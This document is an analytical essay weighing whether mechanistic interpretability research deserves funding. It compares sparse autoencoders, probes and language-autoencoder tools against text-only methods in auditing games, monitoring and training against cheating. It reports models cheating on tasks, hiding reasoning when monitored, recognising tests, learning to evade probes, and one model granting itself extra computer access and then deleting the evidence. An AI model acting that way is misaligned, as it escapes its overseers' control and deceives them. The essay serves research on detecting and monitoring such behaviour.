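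Segerie also thought that interpretability was nowhere near detecting deception, the main reason many people gave for doing it. Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive AI, had sorted interpretability tools into eight levels, and only the highest two offered a way to combat deception. Segerie put the field at level two. The tools might also find nothing because a model that would seize power if it saw an opportunity may have no plan for doing so when researchers examine it. Hubinger compared this to a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle.

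Segerie expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, the discovery would have come from ordinary prompting. He wanted more work on attacking models, building small deceptive models to study, and reading models' written reasoning. He thought there was about a 60% chance that the first dangerous models would have to do much of their reasoning in fairly readable English, while the researcher who proposed this hypothesis put the chance at 20%.

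Hubinger replied that other ways of dealing with deception seemed even harder, because a model doesn't have to write out its deception in a readable form. OpenAI's later study of models that cheated on programming tasks gives some support to both Hubinger and Segerie. The models' written reasoning revealed the cheating, but often stopped revealing it once the researchers used that reasoning in training.

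Segerie's most confident criticism was of a plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. He argued that a single feature is neither safe nor dangerous. A feature that responds to pictures of guns could belong to a weapon or to a system that warns people about weapons. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or knowing when a test is under way, combine many ordinary features. To recognise its situation, a model may need features that represent the date, its location and its users' needs, and it needs those same features to be useful.

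He also saw a dilemma for full reverse engineering. If researchers could rewrite GPT-4 as a readable program, they could also improve it, which might be very dangerous. If they produced only a rough map showing that the model could write code and hack, they would already have learned that from ordinary evaluations. But the dilemma leaves out explanations that answer one narrow question, such as whether a model behaves well because it has recognised a test. Such an explanation wouldn't let anyone rebuild the model, and researchers might not be able to get it from an evaluation.

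Segerie was more hopeful about a variant of adversarial training. Developers normally look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. In this variant, they would alter the model's activations directly and wouldn't need a realistic prompt. He was "kind of excited" about the idea, though he knew of no test of the exact procedure.

He also valued interpretability as a way to draw people into AI safety, but thought too many newcomers were choosing it. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety, were on interpretability. Someone who had helped run the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and weren't a sign of what students would do next. Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the essay as a whole, but thought Segerie's figures showed that junior researchers were probably giving the subject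 too much weight. Nanda had reached a similar view by 2025.

### What Segerie would fund, and what he changed his mind about

Segerie wanted more money and people for benchmarks of dangerous abilities, technical work that helps governments write and enforce rules, public demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and research on attacking and defending models. He also recommended public education, and guessed that two popular YouTube channels had reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. He gave no figures for this and later said he would need some before drawing a firm conclusion.

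His larger aim was to slow the development of powerful AI, perhaps for decades. He pointed out that people understand nuclear weapons very well and are still in danger from them, and that many AI disasters wouldn't involve a deceptive model. He acknowledged that a version of this argument applies to all AI alignment research. A funder who expects companies to build very capable systems soon, whatever safety advocates do, should give this part of his case less weight when choosing between interpretability and AI control.

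In a later review of his own essay, Segerie wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he was impressed by methods that read or change patterns across many neurons. He now thought that calling the detection of deception "out of reach" was too strong, and that he should have given more credit to the value of scientific understanding. He also accepted that the AlphaZero study, in which grandmasters learned new ideas from a chess program's internals, was partial evidence against his claim that people could learn nothing new this way.

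He changed his funding priorities much less. He still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional methods on a realistic task, apart from tasks that were about interpretability. He also thought that evaluations and companies' safety policies had done more to reduce risk. By then he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to do the kind of work he had recommended.

### A long record of disappointing techniques

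Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, based their case on the field's history. They argued that companies and research institutes had spent millions of dollars over about 15 years on findings that caused brief excitement but didn't last, and they gave five examples.

- Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, tries to show what makes a single neuron in an image classifier active. Some neurons seemed to respond to one thing, such as whiskers, but many respond to several. The pictures are often too strange to interpret unless researchers choose the best ones.
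- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. One test found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set parts of the model to random values, so the maps could hardly show what the model had learned.
- In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a clear pattern. The pattern disappeared when they used a different set of texts.
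- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months looking for the components that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. The components they found explained its behaviour less well after a slight change in the format of the questions.
- Sparse autoencoders disappointed Google DeepMind's team, which cut back its work on them in March 2025 after results that included losing to a simple baseline at spotting harmful requests.

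The list shows that interpretability researchers have often believed explanations that turned out to be wrong or incomplete. It is weaker evidence about the return on their research, because it doesn't show how many other projects succeeded, and Hendrycks and Hiscott didn't estimate what the failures cost. The list would also be shorter under a narrow definition of the field. Barez and colleagues, for instance, classify saliency maps separately from mechanistic interpretability because the maps link a model's output to its input without explaining the computation in between.

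### Do complex systems resist explanation from the bottom up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think these techniques failed because they start at too low a level. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences contributed. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the behavior of a large AI model to be hard to explain for the same reason.

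They also argue that an advanced model is too large to be fully captured by an explanation a person can hold in mind. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while such an explanation may fill less than a kilobyte, around a billionth as much. If the explanation captured everything the model did, nobody would have needed such a large model. A simplified explanation therefore has to leave something out, probably the rare cases where no simple rule applies, which are often the cases where a system does something dangerous.

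This is a good argument against seeking complete understanding of a model but a weaker one against trying to answer particular questions about it. The induction circuit takes only a few sentences to explain, even though the model containing it is too complex for anyone to grasp. Rare cases are still a problem for partial explanations, because one that holds for 99.9% of inputs could miss the single input that makes a model sabotage its developers' work. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since they can cover only a small sample of inputs.

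Other writers disagree about whether the difficulty is one of principle. *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it there. Running it isn't much help if its first mistake could be catastrophic. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could find it, but argues that training produces only a special class of networks, and that researchers may be able to rule out such deception within that class.

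### An alternative that also looks inside

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. Researchers can use these patterns to steer a model, for instance towards honesty. They report that such methods have helped remove dangerous knowledge from models and make them more resistant to attacks. Hendrycks and Hiscott were partly promoting their own side's research, since their essay describes these results as work that "we" have done.

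Many people would count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, and Barez and colleagues cover it in their survey of the field. Google DeepMind's team recommends steering, a representation engineering technique, whenever it works, though the team's narrower definition of the field would often exclude it. So part of the dispute is about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott count saliency maps among the field's failures but leave representation engineering out of its successes, and both choices make the return look worse.

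The critics disagree with the field's supporters about which projects deserve money. A funder who followed their advice would give less to circuits and sparse autoencoders and more to steering and related methods. They want mechanistic research to continue on a smaller budget, and they want safety plans that assume it will fail. Hendrycks wrote that he had been pointing out the limits of interpretability for years, so his position wasn't a sudden reaction to Google DeepMind's change of direction.

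Representation engineering, the proposed alternative to circuit research, also has problems. Barez and colleagues report that a steering pattern found with one set of examples often works less well on a related task. The pattern can also fail without raising an error, and the model then goes back to its old behaviour. Funders should therefore ask for the same evidence from representation engineering as from circuit research.

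### False confidence and a claim to governments

Partial understanding could do harm if people mistake it for full understanding. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and the deception is equally likely to be anywhere in the model's computation. Researchers examine 30% of that computation with a method that never misses deception in the part it covers. If they find nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls only from 10% to about 7%. A company that took this result as proof of safety might release a model it would otherwise have held back.

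Even careful explanations can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies of networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a square. These networks were tiny compared with a commercial language model. In 2023, one team published an explanation of how the networks combined the elements. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third showed that both were incomplete.

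The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has already used exaggerated claims about interpretability in lobbying. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the firm told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that unspecified recent advances had "resolved" the "black box" problem that supporters of AI safety guidelines often mention. Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter to the president, later admitted that the claim was wrong and said he hadn't proofread the letter.

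Segerie also suspected that some safety research mainly serves to make AI companies' development of more powerful models look responsible. Interpretability may suit this purpose because its results can be striking even when they explain very little.

Defenders of the field can reply that its researchers were among the first to correct Andreessen Horowitz. They can add that the firm cited no finding, so it might have made the same claim if the field had been half the size. Behavioural tests can also create false confidence, especially when a model detects that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and combine their analysis with other tests. Researchers would then report that they found no deception circuit among the components they checked, which is a much weaker claim than that no such circuit exists. Funders could require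 this of grantees at almost no cost, though lobbyists could still leave out the qualification.

### Help for developers and attackers

Some critics fear that interpretability will speed up the development of dangerous AI. Segerie argued that developers can measure a model's speed and accuracy much more easily than its safety, so they will find it easier to use new insights to make models more powerful than to make them safer. He believed this had already begun. Research on induction circuits had influenced the design of new kinds of model, and a method for making models run faster closely resembled one researchers use to read a model's intermediate guesses. He also cited Nate Soares, who had urged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI capabilities.

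Interpretability research could also help attackers. If researchers publish how a model refuses dangerous requests, someone with access to the model may find it easier to get around the refusal. Barez and colleagues add that people can use methods for correcting a model's false beliefs to insert new false ones.

A researcher at Google DeepMind replied to Segerie that this objection applies to almost any technique for building AI that does what people want. Barez and colleagues think the danger is a reason to publish carefully but not to restrict the research, because openness also lets outsiders check results and find weaknesses. They recommend that researchers who find a serious weakness in a released model work with its developer to fix it before publishing the details.

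Segerie later decided that he had probably been wrong about this. He wrote in his review that interpretability had not yet significantly improved what AI can do, and that it seemed easier to use it to remove abilities than to add them. But he wouldn't have been very surprised if it led to a much more efficient way of training AI. The objection could become stronger as start-ups such as Goodfire sell tools for reshaping models, since their customers will often want better performance. For now, the objection gives funders more reason to be careful about particular projects than to cut the whole field.

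### Is adoption worth more than research?

In *AI Safety Landscape & Strategic Gaps*, Michael Dickens (2025) questioned spending on any kind of research. He thought far too few people were working to get companies and governments to act on what researchers had already found. He also put the chance that AI would radically transform society within five years at 25–75%, which would leave little time for research that takes a long time to become useful.

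The think tank Rethink Priorities commissioned the report and prepared its summary. The summary mentions 34 areas and 77 organisations, but Dickens wrote that he had examined only two parts of the field in any depth, advocacy about extinction risk from AI and the effects of advanced AI on animals. He spent three months on the work and set technical research aside because it was much less neglected, and because other people knew more about it and were already looking for gaps there.

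The summary also says that "quick estimates" put funding for getting safety ideas adopted at less than 10% of funding for research. Dickens wrote that he had made no serious attempt to measure the split. He had asked ChatGPT's research tool for a tally, which showed about twice as many people and twice as much money in research as in policy. He noticed some miscounts and thought the true ratio tilted further toward research, because most of the "policy" work in the tally was either research or unrelated to extinction. He also cited Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate.

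The 2025 census of safety organisations allows a rough check of the summary's figure. If one in four of its 500 or so non-technical workers is an advocate, there are about 125 advocates and 975 researchers, a ratio of about 13%. This estimate counts people instead of money and assumes every non-technical worker is either an advocate or a policy researcher. It suggests that the summary's figure may be roughly right, but it doesn't show that advocates would use extra money well.

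Dickens would pay people to talk to lawmakers about the risk of extinction and to draft bills, since it is easier for a lawmaker to sponsor a finished bill than to write one. He would also fund efforts to make AI models treat animals better and short studies of how advanced AI might affect animals. A commenter who serves on several international AI working groups described a similar shortage of people in the bodies that write technical standards. Large companies employ people mainly to attend the meetings, while most safety experts have to fit them in around other work.

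Dickens thought the political prospects were reasonable. The public favoured regulation, and California's legislature had passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it. But Dickens had no background in policy and acknowledged that some people he respected expected advocacy to backfire. He believed it already had, because warnings about how important AI would be had encouraged people to build it.

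Adoption also depends on having useful methods to adopt. A law requiring companies to check their models for hidden aims would achieve little if no test could detect those aims. In his reply to Segerie, Hubinger argued that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability, which would matter a great deal if governments came to rely on evaluations. Ngo added that most coordination research helps people act now but doesn't help them learn how to do better in the long run.

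Dickens's argument counts against research on AI control and evaluations as much as against interpretability, so a funder who accepts it should first consider spending less on technical research overall. A funder who can support only technical work could still apply the argument on a smaller scale, for instance by helping more companies use probes that already work before paying for another kind of sparse autoencoder.

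## Does looking inside models beat cheaper methods?

Simple probes often beat more elaborate interpretability tools. In several recent tests, an AI auditor that could only read a model's output or prompt it did at least as well as one that could also examine the model's activations. Tools that look inside models have done best on models with flaws planted by researchers, and in monitoring, where a probe's low cost matters as much as its accuracy.

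To find out whether looking inside a model is necessary, researchers have to compare a method that uses the model's activations with one that uses only text. They have published fewer of these comparisons than comparisons between internal tools. Probes and sparse autoencoders, for example, both use activations, so comparing them can only show which of the two is better.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

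In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test that helped persuade their team to cut back its work on SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals one day, they should already be useful for a task outside interpretability. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks.

A detector for this job has to work on disguises that weren't in its training examples, and the team expected SAEs to have an advantage at this. A probe built from a few clean concepts, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the examples than a probe that uses all the activations.

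The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, using a small Google model, Gemma 2 9B. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, and the test prompts included two new ones. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as those that quoted a dangerous request but just asked the model to count the words in it.

The ordinary probe scored above 0.99 on the new prompts. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

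Part of the explanation is that SAEs lose information. When Smith and colleagues fitted an ordinary probe to an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score on the new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. They couldn't tell whether better SAEs would fix the rest of the problem. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle.

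The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. One feature that separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws before the final comparison. The ordinary probe would presumably have learned the same false cues, so the published scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

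Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison over many data sets. SAE probes occasionally did better on individual data sets, but the researchers found no way to consistently improve a set of ordinary methods by adding SAE probes. They also found flaws in data without using SAEs, for instance by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. An informal account of the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes the final results as substantially more negative than those the researchers had posted a few months earlier.

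These two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But other groups got similar results. Apollo Research found that ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAEs did poorly at steering models, and prompting worked better. An Anthropic team did find that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when it took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues suspected that a probe able to weigh different parts of the prompt would have done as well.

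A test on artificial data gives more direct evidence that SAEs miss much of what they are meant to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built the data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the SAEs should find. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to separate than artificial data, and nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against.

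Together, these results are strong evidence that someone who knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it should start with an ordinary probe. They provide much less evidence about how to find something nobody has thought to label.

### Finding a flaw that researchers planted

Auditing games test whether teams can find an objective hidden in a model. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the company's researchers trained a hidden objective into a model, and three of the four teams found it. All three could examine both the model's internals and its training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and did not find it.

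The result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it is often taken to be, because the successful teams had both the training documents and access to the model's internals, while the unsuccessful team had neither. Some of the successful teams relied heavily on the documents. A fairer test would have included a team with the documents but no access to the internals. If that team had succeeded just as quickly, the internal tools would have added little.

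*AuditBench* (2026) made the comparison more systematic by replacing the human teams with an AI agent and giving it different tools. The researchers planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in the target models, varying both how they planted them and how they trained the models to conceal them. The most successful tools used only text, with a helper model writing many varied prompts for the agent to try on the target.

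Tools that used model internals came second, and how much they helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. When the target had learned its behaviour from invented documents and had undergone one kind of concealment training, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% without extra tools to 46.9% with an internal tool. The internal tools made almost no difference on average when the target had learned from example conversations.

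Tools can also make an agent perform worse. On the most difficult group of target models, nine of the twelve tools that *AuditBench* tested lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An agent can waste time on a tool or believe its misleading output. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on this group and 51.3% on the easiest one, so a researcher who tested a new tool only on the easiest models would see much better results than on the hardest.

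Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The training left traces in the activations that were strong enough for simple tools to reveal the subject.

An auditor can search for the secret word in a model trained to keep one by looking at the concepts active at the very start of the model's reply and picking out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. This is a sensible way to find a word that someone recently trained into the model, but it may be useless for finding a tendency that developed gradually during ordinary training and has no unusual concept associated with it.

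When such traces exist, though, internal tools can beat text-only ones. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested several tools on models with emergent misalignment. A tool that turned differences in activations into English scored well above an auditor without internal access. But the best method on average was again a simpler one, which read the differences and needed no training of its own.

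### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated whether internal tools that succeed in auditing games also work on ordinary behaviour. They collected odd model responses to mostly real user prompts, then tested what caused each one by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

In one case, a user asked the open model Gemma 3 27B to explain code that contained a function for choosing random numbers. The model misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

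The researchers turned thousands of such investigations into a prediction test. They gave an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would substantially change the behaviour, and the agent estimated the probability that the claim was true. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims were plausible because they came from guesses that the investigating model had chosen to test.

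Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also use a tool that read the target's activations, up to five times for each claim. The three tools were:

- a sparse autoencoder, which listed the most active features at up to 32 places in the conversation, with a description of each
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
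- a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary English.

None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This was true for both main target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers rewrote the instructions by hand, then had another model, Claude Fable 5, try to improve the prompts and settings overnight, but the result did not change.

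The agents did use the tools. In the random-number case, the NLA described the model as probably generating a number "between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names were the cause. But in other cases the readings missed what mattered or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

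This result is more credible because all four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles, NLAs or both, and so had good reason to want a positive result.

The test has limits. The agents could read activations but couldn't change them, because an agent that could intervene could have more or less run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test therefore excluded steering and experiments that switch off parts of a model. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would have scored. Most of the behaviours were also simple, like a coding error or an odd choice in a story. A plan to deceive somebody might be represented more clearly, but that is an optimistic assumption.

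The text-only method was also cheap. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments on edited prompts, cost about $1 to $2 in model usage fees. Some of the cheaper investigating models did the job for less than a tenth of what Opus cost. That price is very hard to beat when a developer can rerun the model with a different prompt. The case for internal tools is stronger when no clean rerun is possible, for example because every prompt that resembles a test also changes other things about the situation.

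### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic uses internal tools in these harder cases and reports some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two examples. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its work, though neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading. In the other, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

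The grading case is probably better evidence for the value of looking inside models, because someone who read only the text had no obvious clue. In the Mythos Preview case, the model had visibly deleted the traces of what it had done, so a suspicious reader might have reached the same conclusion without any special tool.

In their discussion of the prediction test on Anthropic's website, Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare the internal evidence with what a careful reader of the transcript would have concluded. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the internal evidence added. They still think the tools are valuable, but would treat causal claims based on the tools' readings as only suggestive.

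The difference between what a model represented and what caused its behaviour can matter a lot. A tool might indicate that a model regarded bypassing a permission check as legitimate, but this is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. The reading doesn't establish that. Researchers also often take such readings after the model has acted, when the readings may reflect a representation of past deception rather than an intention to deceive.

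Steering can provide the missing evidence because researchers change a model's internal activations and observe the effect. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour reappeared when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. This is still the best example of an internal method changing how a behavioural test should be interpreted. More realistic tests are the obvious alternative, but they are difficult to write for a model that is good at recognising tests.

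English descriptions of activations can also be inaccurate. An NLA consists of two models trained together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. This rewards descriptions that are useful for rebuilding, and some of their claims are false. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true statements. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

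They also tested whether NLAs could bring out what a model knows but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen was more accurate when given the NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when given the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

That is a success for looking inside the model. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. A company auditing a small model can therefore have a stronger model read the same material, but when the company is auditing the strongest model, there is no stronger one to use. This may be the best reason to expect internal tools to matter more at the frontier than in published tests on small models, though it is a guess until someone repeats the test with questions that the strongest models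 can't answer from text.

Longer training didn't reliably help. Every ability that Bazzani and Mossing measured improved early on, but some then stalled or declined, even as the descriptions became better for rebuilding activations. One that stalled was judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, which would also explain the results of the prediction test.

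### What a cheap monitor is worth

Companies already use probes to monitor models in use. Google has deployed them for Gemini, and Anthropic uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The Japanese company Rakuten uses a probe-like detector from Goodfire to find personal information in text so that it doesn't pass private data to other companies. Goodfire had to build the detector without training on real customers' data and make it work in both English and Japanese.

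Discussing this work on the technology podcast Latent Space, Goodfire's staff said they favoured probes over a second language model partly because probes are fast and don't require hosting another large model. They had also found that SAE features sometimes did worse than classifiers trained on raw activations, including at detecting personal information. Goodfire has sold SAE-based tools, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

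Adoption shows that companies find probes worth their small cost, but not how much harm the probes prevent. To judge that, an outsider needs to know how many bad cases a probe catches, how many harmless ones it flags, and what the alternative would have cost.

Goodfire, a company that sells monitoring, published a cost comparison in October 2026. Its monitor checked 1,500 sessions for $51, while a language model that read every step cost $233. The monitor caught 94% of the bad sessions and wrongly flagged 8.7% of the good ones.

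The share of flags that are correct depends on how common bad sessions are. If 1% of the 1,500 sessions are bad, that makes 15 bad sessions. The monitor catches about 14 of them but also flags about 129 of the 1,485 good sessions, so only about one flag in ten is correct. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Bad sessions | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
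| 0.1% | 1 | 130 | 1% |
| 1% | 14 | 129 | 10% |
| 10% | 141 | 117 | 55% |

A company shouldn't shut down every session that such a monitor flags, because in the middle row that would interrupt nine innocent users for each guilty one. It could instead send the 143 flagged sessions to the language model for a closer look. At the language model's average price, this would add about $22, for a total of $73, which is less than a third of $233. The combination can't catch anything the first monitor missed, so at least 6% of bad sessions would get through.

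If people check the flags, their time soon costs more than the computing. At $10 per check, reviewing 143 flags would cost $1,430, and the $182 saved on monitoring would pay for only 18 checks. A more expensive monitor with far fewer false alarms could then be the better purchase. The comparison with a language model that reads every step is also generous, because a small text classifier might be cheaper than either and nearly as accurate. A company choosing a monitor would want that classifier included in the same test.

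### Using probes in training

On 5 November 2026, Goodfire announced a method that uses probes during a model's training. Developers normally reward a model for getting the right answer, regardless of how it got there, which can teach it to cheat. Goodfire's researchers also penalised the model when a probe detected internal activity associated with cheating.

According to Booth, the models in the main experiment had to solve maths puzzles and could open a file of answers but were told not to. Models given ordinary training learned to open it almost every time, while those trained with the probe's penalty almost never did. The researchers then gave both sets of models chess problems with an answer sheet. Although the penalty had applied only to maths, the models trained with it looked at the sheet less than 1% of the time, compared with 99% for those trained without it.

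Goodfire also used the method to make a model less likely to flatter its users. It had earlier shown on Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* how probes could help reduce false statements during training. The effects are large, and the transfer from maths to chess is the most interesting result because developers can't write a penalty for every possible way to cheat.

But opening a forbidden file leaves a record, so a few lines of ordinary software could have detected and penalised the cheating in this experiment at almost no cost. The probe needs to beat that baseline, which it might do by transferring better to new tasks or by catching kinds of cheating that leave no record. Probes are more promising for models that learn to flatter people, because no log file shows which answers are flattery.

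Goodfire's models were also about 1/300 the size of the largest commercial ones. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes work better. But in the secret-word tests in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave clearer results than a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama. These models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't refute Fel, but it suggests that the method won't necessarily improve as models grow.

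The main danger is still that training against a probe may teach the model to evade it. Fel told Booth that recalibrating the probe could make a hidden pattern detectable again, and that more sophisticated statistics could help when recalibration failed. That is a sensible answer when researchers know the pattern has moved. They would have a more serious problem if the model kept cheating but no probe detected it any longer.

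Naomi Saphra, who is usually skeptical of the field's claims, thought the method could be a breakthrough. She added that its practical use would depend partly on whether the improvement justified the human work of finding and interpreting the patterns. TIME discloses in the article that its owner is the chief executive of Salesforce, which has invested in Goodfire.

### Written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

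The cheapest way to find out what a model is planning has often been to read its written reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning was harder to monitor. Booth describes the same trend more generally. Models can be selective about what they write when they detect possible monitoring, and they increasingly reason without writing the steps down.

This weakens one of the main arguments for spending less on interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 argument relied partly on the hope that dangerous models would have to reason in readable English. If they don't, the text-only baseline in many comparisons will become less accurate and easier for internal tools to beat.

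Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning catches 80 of 100 dangerous sessions, and a probe catches half of the 20 it misses, which adds 10. If the reasoning becomes less informative, so that the monitor catches only 50, and the probe still catches half of the rest, it adds 25.

The limited evidence on this point isn't encouraging for current tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues also investigated models that write out their reasoning, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even with the reasoning in view. Internal tools might have helped in such cases, but when the researchers repeated the prediction test on a reasoning model, no tool improved on the transcript.

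Bazzani and Mossing made Qwen3-8B answer maths problems without written working, then checked whether an NLA could describe a plausible method from the activation just before the answer. The NLA sometimes could, and it improved early in its training before getting worse again. However, a plausible method may not be the one the model used, and a judge who has read the problem can also think of plausible methods.

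Monitors of written reasoning will also keep a practical advantage even if they lose some accuracy, because anyone can read the text and it covers the whole session. NLAs are too expensive to run on every word of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried to cut the cost by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made it easier to notice that a model had invented a fact, since the sign of invention persisted throughout the invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that was active in only one place. An auditor who doesn't know what they are looking for can't tell in advance how long a stretch to average.

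The decline of written reasoning is a good reason to develop and test other ways of detecting hidden plans, and probes are an obvious candidate because they cost little. But the decline doesn't by itself raise the value of a tool that has so far added nothing to what the text reveals.

### Do good probes vindicate the costlier research?

Supporters of the field can reasonably cite working probes as evidence that activations contain useful information, but probes are weaker evidence that the money spent on SAEs and circuits was justified. Probes are older than either, and fitting one requires labelled examples but no theory of how the model works. SAEs contributed almost nothing to the probe that beat them in Google DeepMind's test, apart from helping to clean the data.

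The more expensive research could still deserve part of the credit for the results of cheaper probes if it found the things they detect. A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label, whereas an SAE or an NLA can, at least in principle, reveal a concept that nobody had in mind. A researcher can then collect examples of that concept and fit a probe for everyday use. On this view, SAEs and NLAs are for exploration and probes are for routine checks, so comparing them on a known property doesn't test what SAEs and NLAs are meant to do.

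The best remaining argument for the elaborate tools is that they can help researchers work out the cause of a strange behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the original paper on NLAs, which contains some of the few published cases. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA helped trace this to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Opus could guess the cause in all four of the paper's cases from a description of the behaviour alone.

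These four cases are therefore poor evidence that the NLA found something a cheaper method would have missed. The NLA may still be useful, because guessing a cause is easier than knowing which of several guesses is right, and the researchers who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. The case in which Opus 4.8 seemed to be thinking about an unmentioned grader is a better candidate, though it would be more convincing if someone had first asked another model to read the same transcripts and point out anything odd.

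It is also hard to say how much credit interpretability research deserves for steering. To steer Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers needed the idea that a model may represent a concept as a direction in its activations, but not a catalogue of features. Interpretability researchers have done a lot to develop and test that idea, but it is older than most of the spending on SAEs.

The successes of probes and steering are a good reason to fund access to models' internals and people who know how to use them, but a weak reason to fund larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Defending that spending requires a case in which an SAE, an NLA or a circuit led to the discovery of a real fault in a model that nobody had tampered with, after a competent attempt to find the fault from the text had failed.

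## Can understanding improve fast enough to matter?

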